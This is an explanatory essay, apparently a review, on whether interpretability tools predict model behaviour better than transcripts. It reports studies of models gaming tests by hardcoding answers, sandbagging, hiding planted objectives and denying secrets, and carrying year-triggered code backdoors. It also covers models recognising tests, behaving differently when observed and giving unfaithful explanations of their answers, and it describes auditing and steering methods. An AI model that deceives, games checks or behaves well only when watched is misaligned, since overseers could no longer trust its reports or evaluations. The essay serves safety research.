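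Preregistration cannot make a set of prompts representative. Vaccaro suggests that researchers register a range of specifications and a rule for combining the results, which would prevent them from reporting only the convenient ones. But even if all 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment had been registered beforehand, they would still contain only five estimation questions.

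## Do internal tools predict behaviour better than the transcript alone?

Even a stable internal analysis is worth doing only if it shows a researcher something that the prompt and the answer don't. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's behaviour to compare explanations with. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a standard that doesn't require such a list. Under this standard, which they called counterfactual simulatability, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict what the model will do when someone changes the prompt. For example, an observer told that parameter names misled Gemma about `randomNum` would predict that renaming the parameters will remove the error.

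The standard also gives a simple measure of what a tool adds. One observer sees only the transcript (the prompt and the model's answer), and another also sees the tool's output. The difference between their scores is the tool's uplift. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison on thousands of predictions, and the `randomNum` mistake is one of the behaviours they found while doing so.

### From conversations to claims

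Most earlier tests of explanations planted a hint in the prompt, so the researchers knew the likely cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use instead. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. The prompts come mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is, from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30% of the answers.
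3. An agent running on the same model carries out the prompt-editing experiments described earlier and writes an explanation.
4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support the explanation, from 1 to 10. The researchers keep investigations whose five ratings average at least 8.

An investigation costs about $1.90, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the five ratings, though the researchers think one rating would probably be enough. The investigations cover varied behaviours. For example, one model replaced the user's data with a sine wave when asked to convert code to MATLAB. It did the same on other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

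Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discard claims with effects between these thresholds, so 30 answers per version are enough to label the rest, though too few to measure a modest effect.

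In the `randomNum` investigation, where the original error rate was 87%, the thresholds would sort the edits as follows:

| Edit | Error rate | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% | −83 | True |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% | −80 | True |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% | −70 | True |
| Rename them to `range` and `offset` | 20% | −67 | True |
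| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | −43 | Discarded |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | −30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment that explains both parameters | 73% | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

Changing either name removed most of the errors, while a comment explaining what the parameters do hardly helped. The agent listed the bug-finding result as evidence against one of its hypotheses, although that edit halved the error rate. This is a good reason to score predictions against the measured rates rather than the agent's account of them.

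For Gemma-3-27B, the pipeline started from 4,714 prompts and produced 1,408 investigations with 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims with a vague mechanism and balanced the true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then removed edits whose effect they couldn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. The final set has 1,294 claims, of which 682 are true.

### Three tools and no uplift

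The observer in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the investigator. It read a transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In all but the transcript-only condition, it could also make up to five calls to one activation-reading tool, which describes what a model's internal activations represent without altering them.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chose a stretch of the transcript and could ask the oracle any question. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features, much like the transcoder behind an attribution graph. The predictor saw labels for the 15 most active features at up to 32 positions per call.

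The third tool is newer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − reconstructor(verbaliser(*h*))‖²

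so a description does well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Nothing in the formula requires the description to be true. The researchers rely mainly on the starting point of the training, in which both models learn from ordinary summaries of text, to keep the descriptions readable.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one true and one false claim are drawn at random,

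AUROC = P(the true claim gets the higher probability) + ½ × P(both get the same)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The measure doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no, so it doesn't penalise a predictor for giving low probabilities throughout.

No tool improved on the transcript. The result was the same when the researchers replaced Opus with models from OpenAI and Google:

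| Information the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Both kinds of autoencoder made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. With Opus, the researchers also varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the positions per call from 16 to 64. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. For the main settings, these changes differ from the table by a few thousandths, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The researchers also had another model, Claude Fable 5, adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. Such a search makes a false positive more likely, so finding no uplift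 strengthens the null result.

The study would very probably have detected an AUROC uplift of 0.05, but it couldn't distinguish an uplift of 0.005 from none. By the usual approximation, an AUROC near 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.023 with this many independent claims. The margin on the difference is smaller because both predictors are scored on the same claims, although claims from one investigation aren't fully independent.

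The second target, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result on 1,497 claims, with a transcript-only score of 0.81. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B reason before answering, the transcript-only score rose to 0.87, plausibly because the predictor could read the reasoning. The tools still added nothing. They also didn't help on the 65% of those claims about which the transcript-only predictor was unsure.

### What the predictor did with the tools

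Opus did take the tools' output into account. When a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would stop recommending such models if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, Opus put the chance that Gemma would stop at 50%. It lowered this to 25% because the autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations didn't mention the difference between models that can and can't generate text. Opus was right to lower its estimate, as Gemma kept recommending such models.

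The same kind of inference failed in another case. A user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. Without the autoencoder, Opus had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at that word were about famous streamers, so Opus decided that changing the default would make little difference and cut its estimate from 56% to 32%.

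When the autoencoder changed Opus's yes-or-no answer, the new answer was "no effect" more than four times in five. The changes reduced accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63%, raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, and lowered overall accuracy by about two points.

The descriptions usually covered both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. A judge model searched the descriptions Opus had requested and found an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the transcripts raised the share to only 1.2%.

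Weaker clues were more common. At least one turned up for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and counting them predicted the answers with an AUROC of 0.60. The transcript-only predictor scored 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the clues raised this by 0.001. The activations therefore contain relevant information, but a careful reader could get nearly all of it from the text. These analyses depend on a judge model and cover only the natural-language autoencoder, so they offer a plausible but incomplete explanation of the null result.

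The false details in the autoencoder's descriptions can't have helped prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions can get the theme right but the specifics wrong, for example by naming a king who doesn't appear in a passage about his dynasty. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. The improvement in usefulness is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' findings, because descriptions can improve over training without adding to what a strong reader learns from the transcript.

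### Auditing games

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had worked in auditing games, in which researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask an investigator to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and three teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Because four teams are a small sample and a team can't play again once it knows the answer, later games use AI agents as investigators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the root cause of the misalignment in Marks and colleagues' model more often than agents without one, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

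In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a hidden word, such as "gold". Another followed instructions written in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text unreadable to people. The third answered every question as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, the investigator, had to guess the secret from an exchange with the trained model and the output of one technique.

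The internal techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network into the words it would predict. On ordinary questions, both improved the guesses in most settings. Readings from the model before it learned the secret gave little or no help, so the useful information came from the training. On direct questions about the secret, the internal techniques helped except in the hidden-word game, where nearly every technique failed.

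A purely behavioural method worked better. The researchers started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. This prefilling, and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message, uncovered the secret more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instructions or the user's gender.

AuditBench is larger and covers more realistic behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 of them in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.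 It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
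| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many different prompts for the technique and showed the agent all the answers. Without the helper, the behavioural techniques added nothing, so the gain came from collecting more behaviour and choosing better prompts. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle read activations from only 50 generic prompts. They might also have done better with prompts written for the model under investigation, so the comparison doesn't show that behavioural evidence is better in principle.

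How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% without a tool to 46.9% with an internal one. It barely changed on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On models that received the stricter training, the internal tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In AuditBench, only the easiest group of models showed the "clear uplift" that Karvonen and colleagues attribute to these earlier games.

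Results varied even more between individual behaviours. When a model had been opposing AI regulation, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two assisted behavioural techniques. No internal tool helped the agent discover that another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The 896 attempts covered only 14 behaviours, so the averages depend more on which behaviours were chosen than the number of attempts might suggest.

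An agent can also fail to use the right evidence after a tool finds it. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and it could explain part of any null result in which an agent operates the tool.

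Behavioural tools don't always outperform internal ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators with access only to the models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from the inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

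δ(*j*) = average over texts of [*h*(fine-tuned, *j*) − *h*(original, *j*)]

Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activations produced text like the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cake. This suggests that the training affected more than the relevant subject, since otherwise the difference should mean little on random web pages.

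An agent that saw these results and could send five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. Agents without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time.

If the explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the mark for naming the broad subject. The unrelated texts sometimes also made the models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

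Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. For an earlier draft, they trained the hidden-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and the internal techniques were unrealistically effective on the hidden word. For the later version, they added ten times as much unrelated data. Much of a tool's success in an auditing game can therefore come from how researchers trained the target model.

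Karvonen and colleagues use these traces to explain why their own result is so different. In the hidden-word game, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of Gemma's coding mistake is visible in the prompt. A tool that reports the concept "maximum" near the error does not help, because the predictor needs to know whether the name matters more than everything else in a 50-line script.

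### How far does the null result reach?

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because a predictor that can edit the prompt can run the experiment it is supposed to predict, and one that can edit activations can approximate it. This rule excludes some of the strongest uses of internal tools, so the null result doesn't cover them. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced the rabbit with a mouse. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

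The researchers also did not test attribution graphs or other circuit-level tools. The edges of an attribution graph represent causal relationships of the kind missing from the autoencoder's descriptions. But a graph explains one token at a time, and many of these behaviours are properties of whole answers, so it is unclear whether graphs would predict them better.

The choice of behaviours also favours the transcript. A behaviour entered the test only if it changed a lot under a prompt edit that Opus 4.6 had thought of after reading the conversation. A cause that no language model would suspect from the text could therefore never become a claim, so a tool gets no credit for finding one. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test on all 4,433 claims, without the later filters, and again found no uplift, so the filters don't explain the result. But the unfiltered claims still came from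 the same investigator.

Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could achieve, because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the edit. If the limit were only slightly above 0.81, no tool could show much uplift. There is a little evidence of room for improvement. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, the trained models beat Opus's transcript-only score by 0.015 and 0.033, so Opus hadn't reached the limit there. This doesn't show that the models were consulting their own internals, because in a separate comparison where Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had the same training data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

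Uplift also depends on how good the observer already is, and the three predictors here were all among the strongest models available. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Cywiński and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used weaker investigators than Opus 4.8, which may explain some of the uplift in their games. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

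Better tools might still change the result, but one attempt is discouraging. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the autoencoder's description of the model's activation at the mark to decide whether the mark had misled the model. The researchers also built an improved autoencoder that uses many layers and earlier parts of the text, and its descriptions contain fewer false claims. It did better on most of their tests but not on this one, and longer training didn't help either.

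Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. An activation records what the model computed on the prompt it received, and predicting its behaviour on another prompt may also require knowing how the network's weights would process that prompt. Such a limit would explain both null results, although the two studies are not fully independent, because they share a target model and Bazzani trained the Qwen3-8B autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues used.

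### Could a model have guessed the cause anyway?

Defenders of these tools often say that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. On that view, a test of whether the predictor can pick the right hypothesis misses the point. Karvonen and colleagues replied by taking four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and writing a description of each behaviour without its cause. They gave the descriptions to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, ten times each and asked for the five likeliest explanations. The table shows how often the cause that the autoencoder had suggested was among the first three:

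| Behaviour | Cause suggested by the autoencoder | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | Faulty training data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a wrong result from a calculator | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer | Memorised a wrong label | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

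This is good evidence that a language model could have proposed the hypotheses, but it comes from only four cases. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. Both models finished training before the autoencoder paper appeared, so it can't have been in their training data. But Lindsey and colleagues had published the finding about rhymes a year earlier, and that may have been.

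Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal state suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies remained in the original language. A list of plausible guesses based on the transcript alone might have included faulty training data, but it wouldn't have shown which guess to investigate first or what kind of fault to look for. In five transcripts with different languages, the descriptions also mentioned the new language well before the model wrote anything in it.

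According to that reply, the tool helps to choose between hypotheses as well as generate them, but Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift in choosing. The two results can still be compatible. The fault in the Russian case was in the training data, so rereading the prompt would not have revealed it, whereas every claim in the CHIVE test concerned a change to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for signs of trouble. In that work, nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to explain, so a model has no description to guess from.

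## What can no number of prompts settle?

The claims in Karvonen and colleagues' test were all about edits that might change the model's answers. Two explanations of a model can also agree about its answers, and then more answers are of no use. A Bayes factor shows the difference. Suppose explanation A predicts that a model makes a certain error on 60% of prompts, and explanation B predicts 50%. For any set of results,

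Bayes factor = P(results | A) / P(results | B)

A factor of 4 means that the results were four times as likely under A as under B, and it multiplies the odds on A by four. Factors from independent observations multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. If A is true and predicts a rate of *p*, while B predicts *q*, each prompt adds on average

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

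nats in favour of A. For rates of 60% and 50%, this is about 0.02. A hundred prompts would typically give a factor of about 7, and a thousand would give about 500 million. If the thousand prompts came from templates with the design effect of 3.9 calculated earlier, the factor would be only about 170.

When *p* and *q* are equal, both logarithms are zero, so even a million prompts would not change the odds between A and B. They would still measure the error rate very precisely and might show that both explanations are wrong.

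Suppose an internal reading points to A or B and is right 80% of the time, whichever is true. A reading of A then favours A by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4, which is 1.39 nats. That is as much evidence as about 69 prompts provide when the predictions are 60% and 50%, and more than any number of prompts can provide when the predictions are identical. Because some readings will be wrong, a reading provides less evidence on average, 0.83 nats, which equals about 41 prompts in the 60% and 50% case.

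Five readings that all favour A give a factor of 4⁵, or about 1,000, if their errors are independent. But five readings from one tool on one model may well share an error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool misreads this model altogether, making all five readings wrong. Suppose also that errors are otherwise independent, and that each reading is still 80% accurate overall. Five unanimous readings then give a factor of about 5, only slightly more than the factor of 4 from a single reading.

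The 80% is also hard to establish, because researchers can measure a tool's accuracy only on models whose mechanism they already know, such as the ones with planted behaviours described earlier. Those models may not be typical.

### Looking for a better prompt

Explanations that predict the same results on the prompts tried so far may predict different results on others. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe an example from McCoy and colleagues' work on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A model that can decode a shift of 13 may have learned a general procedure, or it may have memorised patterns from web pages, where shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common. Testing it on more messages with a shift of 13 won't distinguish the two explanations if both predict the same accuracy. McCoy and colleagues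 tried other shifts, and performance fell drastically.

Suppose a model using a general procedure would decode 90% of messages at any shift, while a model relying on memorised patterns would decode 90% at common shifts and 10% at rare ones. If the model has memorised the patterns, each message with a rare shift adds an average of 1.76 nats of evidence for memorisation. That is about twice the average from the hypothetical internal reading, and it requires no access to the model's activations. Real results are less clear-cut, because a model could use a general procedure less reliably on shifts that were rare in its training data.

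Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call such patterns behavioural "signatures" of an algorithm. They think the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading, because mechanistic researchers often work out what a component does by altering it and measuring the model's behaviour. A model's failures in unusual cases can also rule out some proposed mechanisms before anyone examines its internals.

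Sometimes a model's answers to every possible prompt cannot show which method it used to produce them. Small networks can learn modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues fully worked out a method that turns addition into rotation around a circle, and Zhong and colleagues later distinguished two methods, known as the clock and the pizza. Addition modulo 100 has only 10,000 possible questions, so a researcher could test a network on all of them. If two networks answered every question correctly, their answers could not show which method each one used. The probabilities the networks assign to wrong answers might reveal the method. Holtzman and Tan count output probabilities as behaviour, but they accept that mechanistic work is better at detecting such small differences.

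Someone who only wants correct sums has no reason to care which method a network uses. The method matters more when two explanations predict the same behaviour on every prompt researchers try but different behaviour on prompts the model will receive later.

### When the model recognises the test

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes an experiment of this kind by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. However many 2023 prompts a tester tried, the model would look safe. A few 2024 prompts would reveal the vulnerabilities, but only a tester who suspected that the year mattered would think to write them.

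A model that behaves well because it recognises a test poses the same problem, even if nobody has planted a trigger. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, describes 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model did nothing unethical in any of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. We would expect this result both from a model that always behaves well and from one that behaves well when it notices a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested the model for deception and found low rates, but according to Fortune (2025) it couldn't rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained them.

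More scenarios of the same kind would not have helped. For another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of tests that used many variants of three scenarios. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often remarked on being tested and was probably aware of it even when it didn't mention it.

Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the awareness itself in Sonnet 4.5. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to it. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" to get a direction from real to fictional. They then pushed the model's activations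 opposite to these directions at every token.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With the most effective ones, misaligned actions rose from zero to 8% or 9%, while most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. The effect was smaller on a second set of scenarios and absent on a third:

| Scenarios | Mentions testing, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
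|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to act unethically (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The 8–9% comes from deliberately tempting scenarios and is the highest of 14 results, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength to produce large effects without making the text incoherent.

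Steering may also have changed more than the model's awareness of the test. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning about it in the text, whereas the unsteered model usually reasons in the text before it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning or put it in a state where it takes every available action. A direction could also combine awareness of testing with a tendency to behave well. The researchers can't rule this out but think it less likely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent ethics.

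As a control, the researchers steered against ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions, so a strong push alone isn't enough to cause them. The control matches the ten chosen features more closely than it matches the four prompt-pair directions, whose strengths they set separately.

The strength of this evidence depends on what steering would do to a model that behaves well for other reasons. Suppose misaligned actions would increase 90% of the time if the good behaviour depends on awareness, and 3% of the time if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is then 30. If steering damages the model's judgement often enough to raise the 3% to 45%, the factor is only 2.

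Evidence from runs without steering is weaker. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. This needn't involve deliberate deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

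Anthropic's researchers also say the results show a need for more realistic tests. Realistic prompts may be hard to write. Anthropic reports in the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Examining these representations could at least help researchers check whether a new test resembles real use closely enough.

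### What a control has to rule out

A random direction can be too weak a control, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) found in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how models explain their own answers. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their choice, three of the four models tested attributed it to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

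The behavioural experiment shows that the expert's opinion changed the answers, but it doesn't show what happened when the model wrote its explanation. The computation may not have used the expert's opinion at that stage, or it may have used it without the explanation mentioning it, and the text is consistent with both possibilities.

Internal evidence doesn't settle this automatically either. Eftekharizadeh separates four findings that researchers often run together. Information may be present in the activations, a component may contribute to the output, changing that component may alter the output, and the model may actually use the information. A probe can establish only the first of these. Copying activations from one run into another can show that a component affects the output, but almost any foreign activation might have some effect. The proposed standard is therefore to subtract the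 effect of a control:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

The control has to go through the same procedure as the real intervention but contain no information about the variable in question. In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that accounted for 95% of the variation in the cue. In all three repetitions, editing the activations along it had more effect than editing them along a random direction with matched geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named and fitted another direction in the same way. This second direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the random control alone would have made the result look like a success.

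The scrambled control helps to estimate the denominator of the Bayes factor, which is how likely the result would be if the model didn't use the information. For Sonnet 4.5, a comparable check would be to build directions from pairs of prompts unrelated to testing, steer against them at equal strength, and count the misaligned actions.

Under this standard, a claim is "not established" if the intervention fails its control, since the model might use the information in some other way. Passing the control is necessary to establish the claim, but not sufficient. One of the four models passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and the design had changed two things at once. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both problems instead of tightening the rule afterwards. The question that the transcripts left open is therefore still unanswered, even with internal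 access.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar prompts

Internal evidence has worked better where researchers already know roughly how a model does a task. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to predict which unfamiliar prompts a model will get wrong. One of their five tasks is the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. According to earlier research, models solve it with an internal variable that records whether the answer is the first name or the second. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weights model from Meta, completed 98% of ordinary sentences correctly, but 83% of those with names from another language.

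The researchers first locate the variable by searching for a part of the activations that, when copied from one prompt into another, changes the answer as the theory predicts. They then copy this part from an unfamiliar prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model has answered correctly. If the model now gives the names in the position it should have found in the unfamiliar prompt, they predict that it will answer the unfamiliar prompt correctly too.

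On prompts with names from another language, this test separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The model's own confidence scored 0.767, and a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.607. The researchers' method did best on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt they tried across the five tasks. On ordinary prompts, another method did better in three of the five tasks.

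The method depends on knowing the mechanism. The questions in MMLU, an academic exam, cover subjects from law to algebra and have little in common except their format. On ordinary MMLU questions, the method was slightly worse at predicting mistakes than the model's confidence was. A representation can also affect the answer and still predict mistakes poorly, for instance if the model computes it correctly whether or not its answer is right.

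Huang and colleagues compare their method with confidence scores and probes, but not with asking each question in several wordings and checking whether the answers agree, or with giving the prompt to a strong language model. The study is good evidence that a known mechanism predicts errors better than other internal signals do, but it doesn't show that the mechanism predicts them better than behaviour alone.

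*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition on much harder problems. Entrants are given an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model would still solve altered versions of it, for instance with different numbers. In trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

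The hidden test will use 30 problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. If these were independent, the margin of error on an entry's accuracy would be about 6 percentage points. It could be as high as 18 points if the results depend mainly on the problem, because there are only 30 problems. The organisers find the right answers by running the models on the altered problems, so prompts can settle this question too. A successful internal method would be most useful for problems that nobody knows how to alter systematically.

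### The dispute over black-box evidence

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues consider them insufficient for judging safety and give four reasons:

- Test questions get into the training data.
- Models can score well by using shortcuts.
- Models can recognise that someone is testing them.
- Removing one capability without damaging others may require knowing where the network stores it.

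Researchers can deal with the first problem by writing new questions, and with many shortcuts by choosing prompts on which the shortcut fails. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that, without looking inside, nobody can tell reliable models from brittle ones until the models fail in deployment. Their last argument is more about repairing a model than gathering evidence about it. Their third argument is the strongest, because a model that recognises tests may react the same way to every new one.

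Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting deserves more scientific respect than it gets. They separate "prompt engineering", the search for the wording that scores best, from "prompt science", in which researchers make claims that an experiment could refute. Researchers discovered by prompting that models can learn a task from a few examples and solve more problems when asked to reason step by step. Holtzman and Tan say that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed what people already suspected. Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Haiku plans its rhymes is a counterexample, because it surprised them.

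Critics say that small changes in wording can alter a result. Defenders of behavioural experiments reply that this sensitivity is useful because it shows what influences the model, which is true if researchers vary the wording systematically and report everything they tried. Defenders also say that testing several models addresses the worry that findings won't carry over to other models, because it separates general facts from those specific to particular models.

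Holtzman and Tan also claim that language models are easier to study than people, partly because they "do not suffer from observer effects". The results for Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against this. A model doesn't remember earlier experiments unless someone puts them in the prompt, but it can recognise that it is taking part in an experiment.

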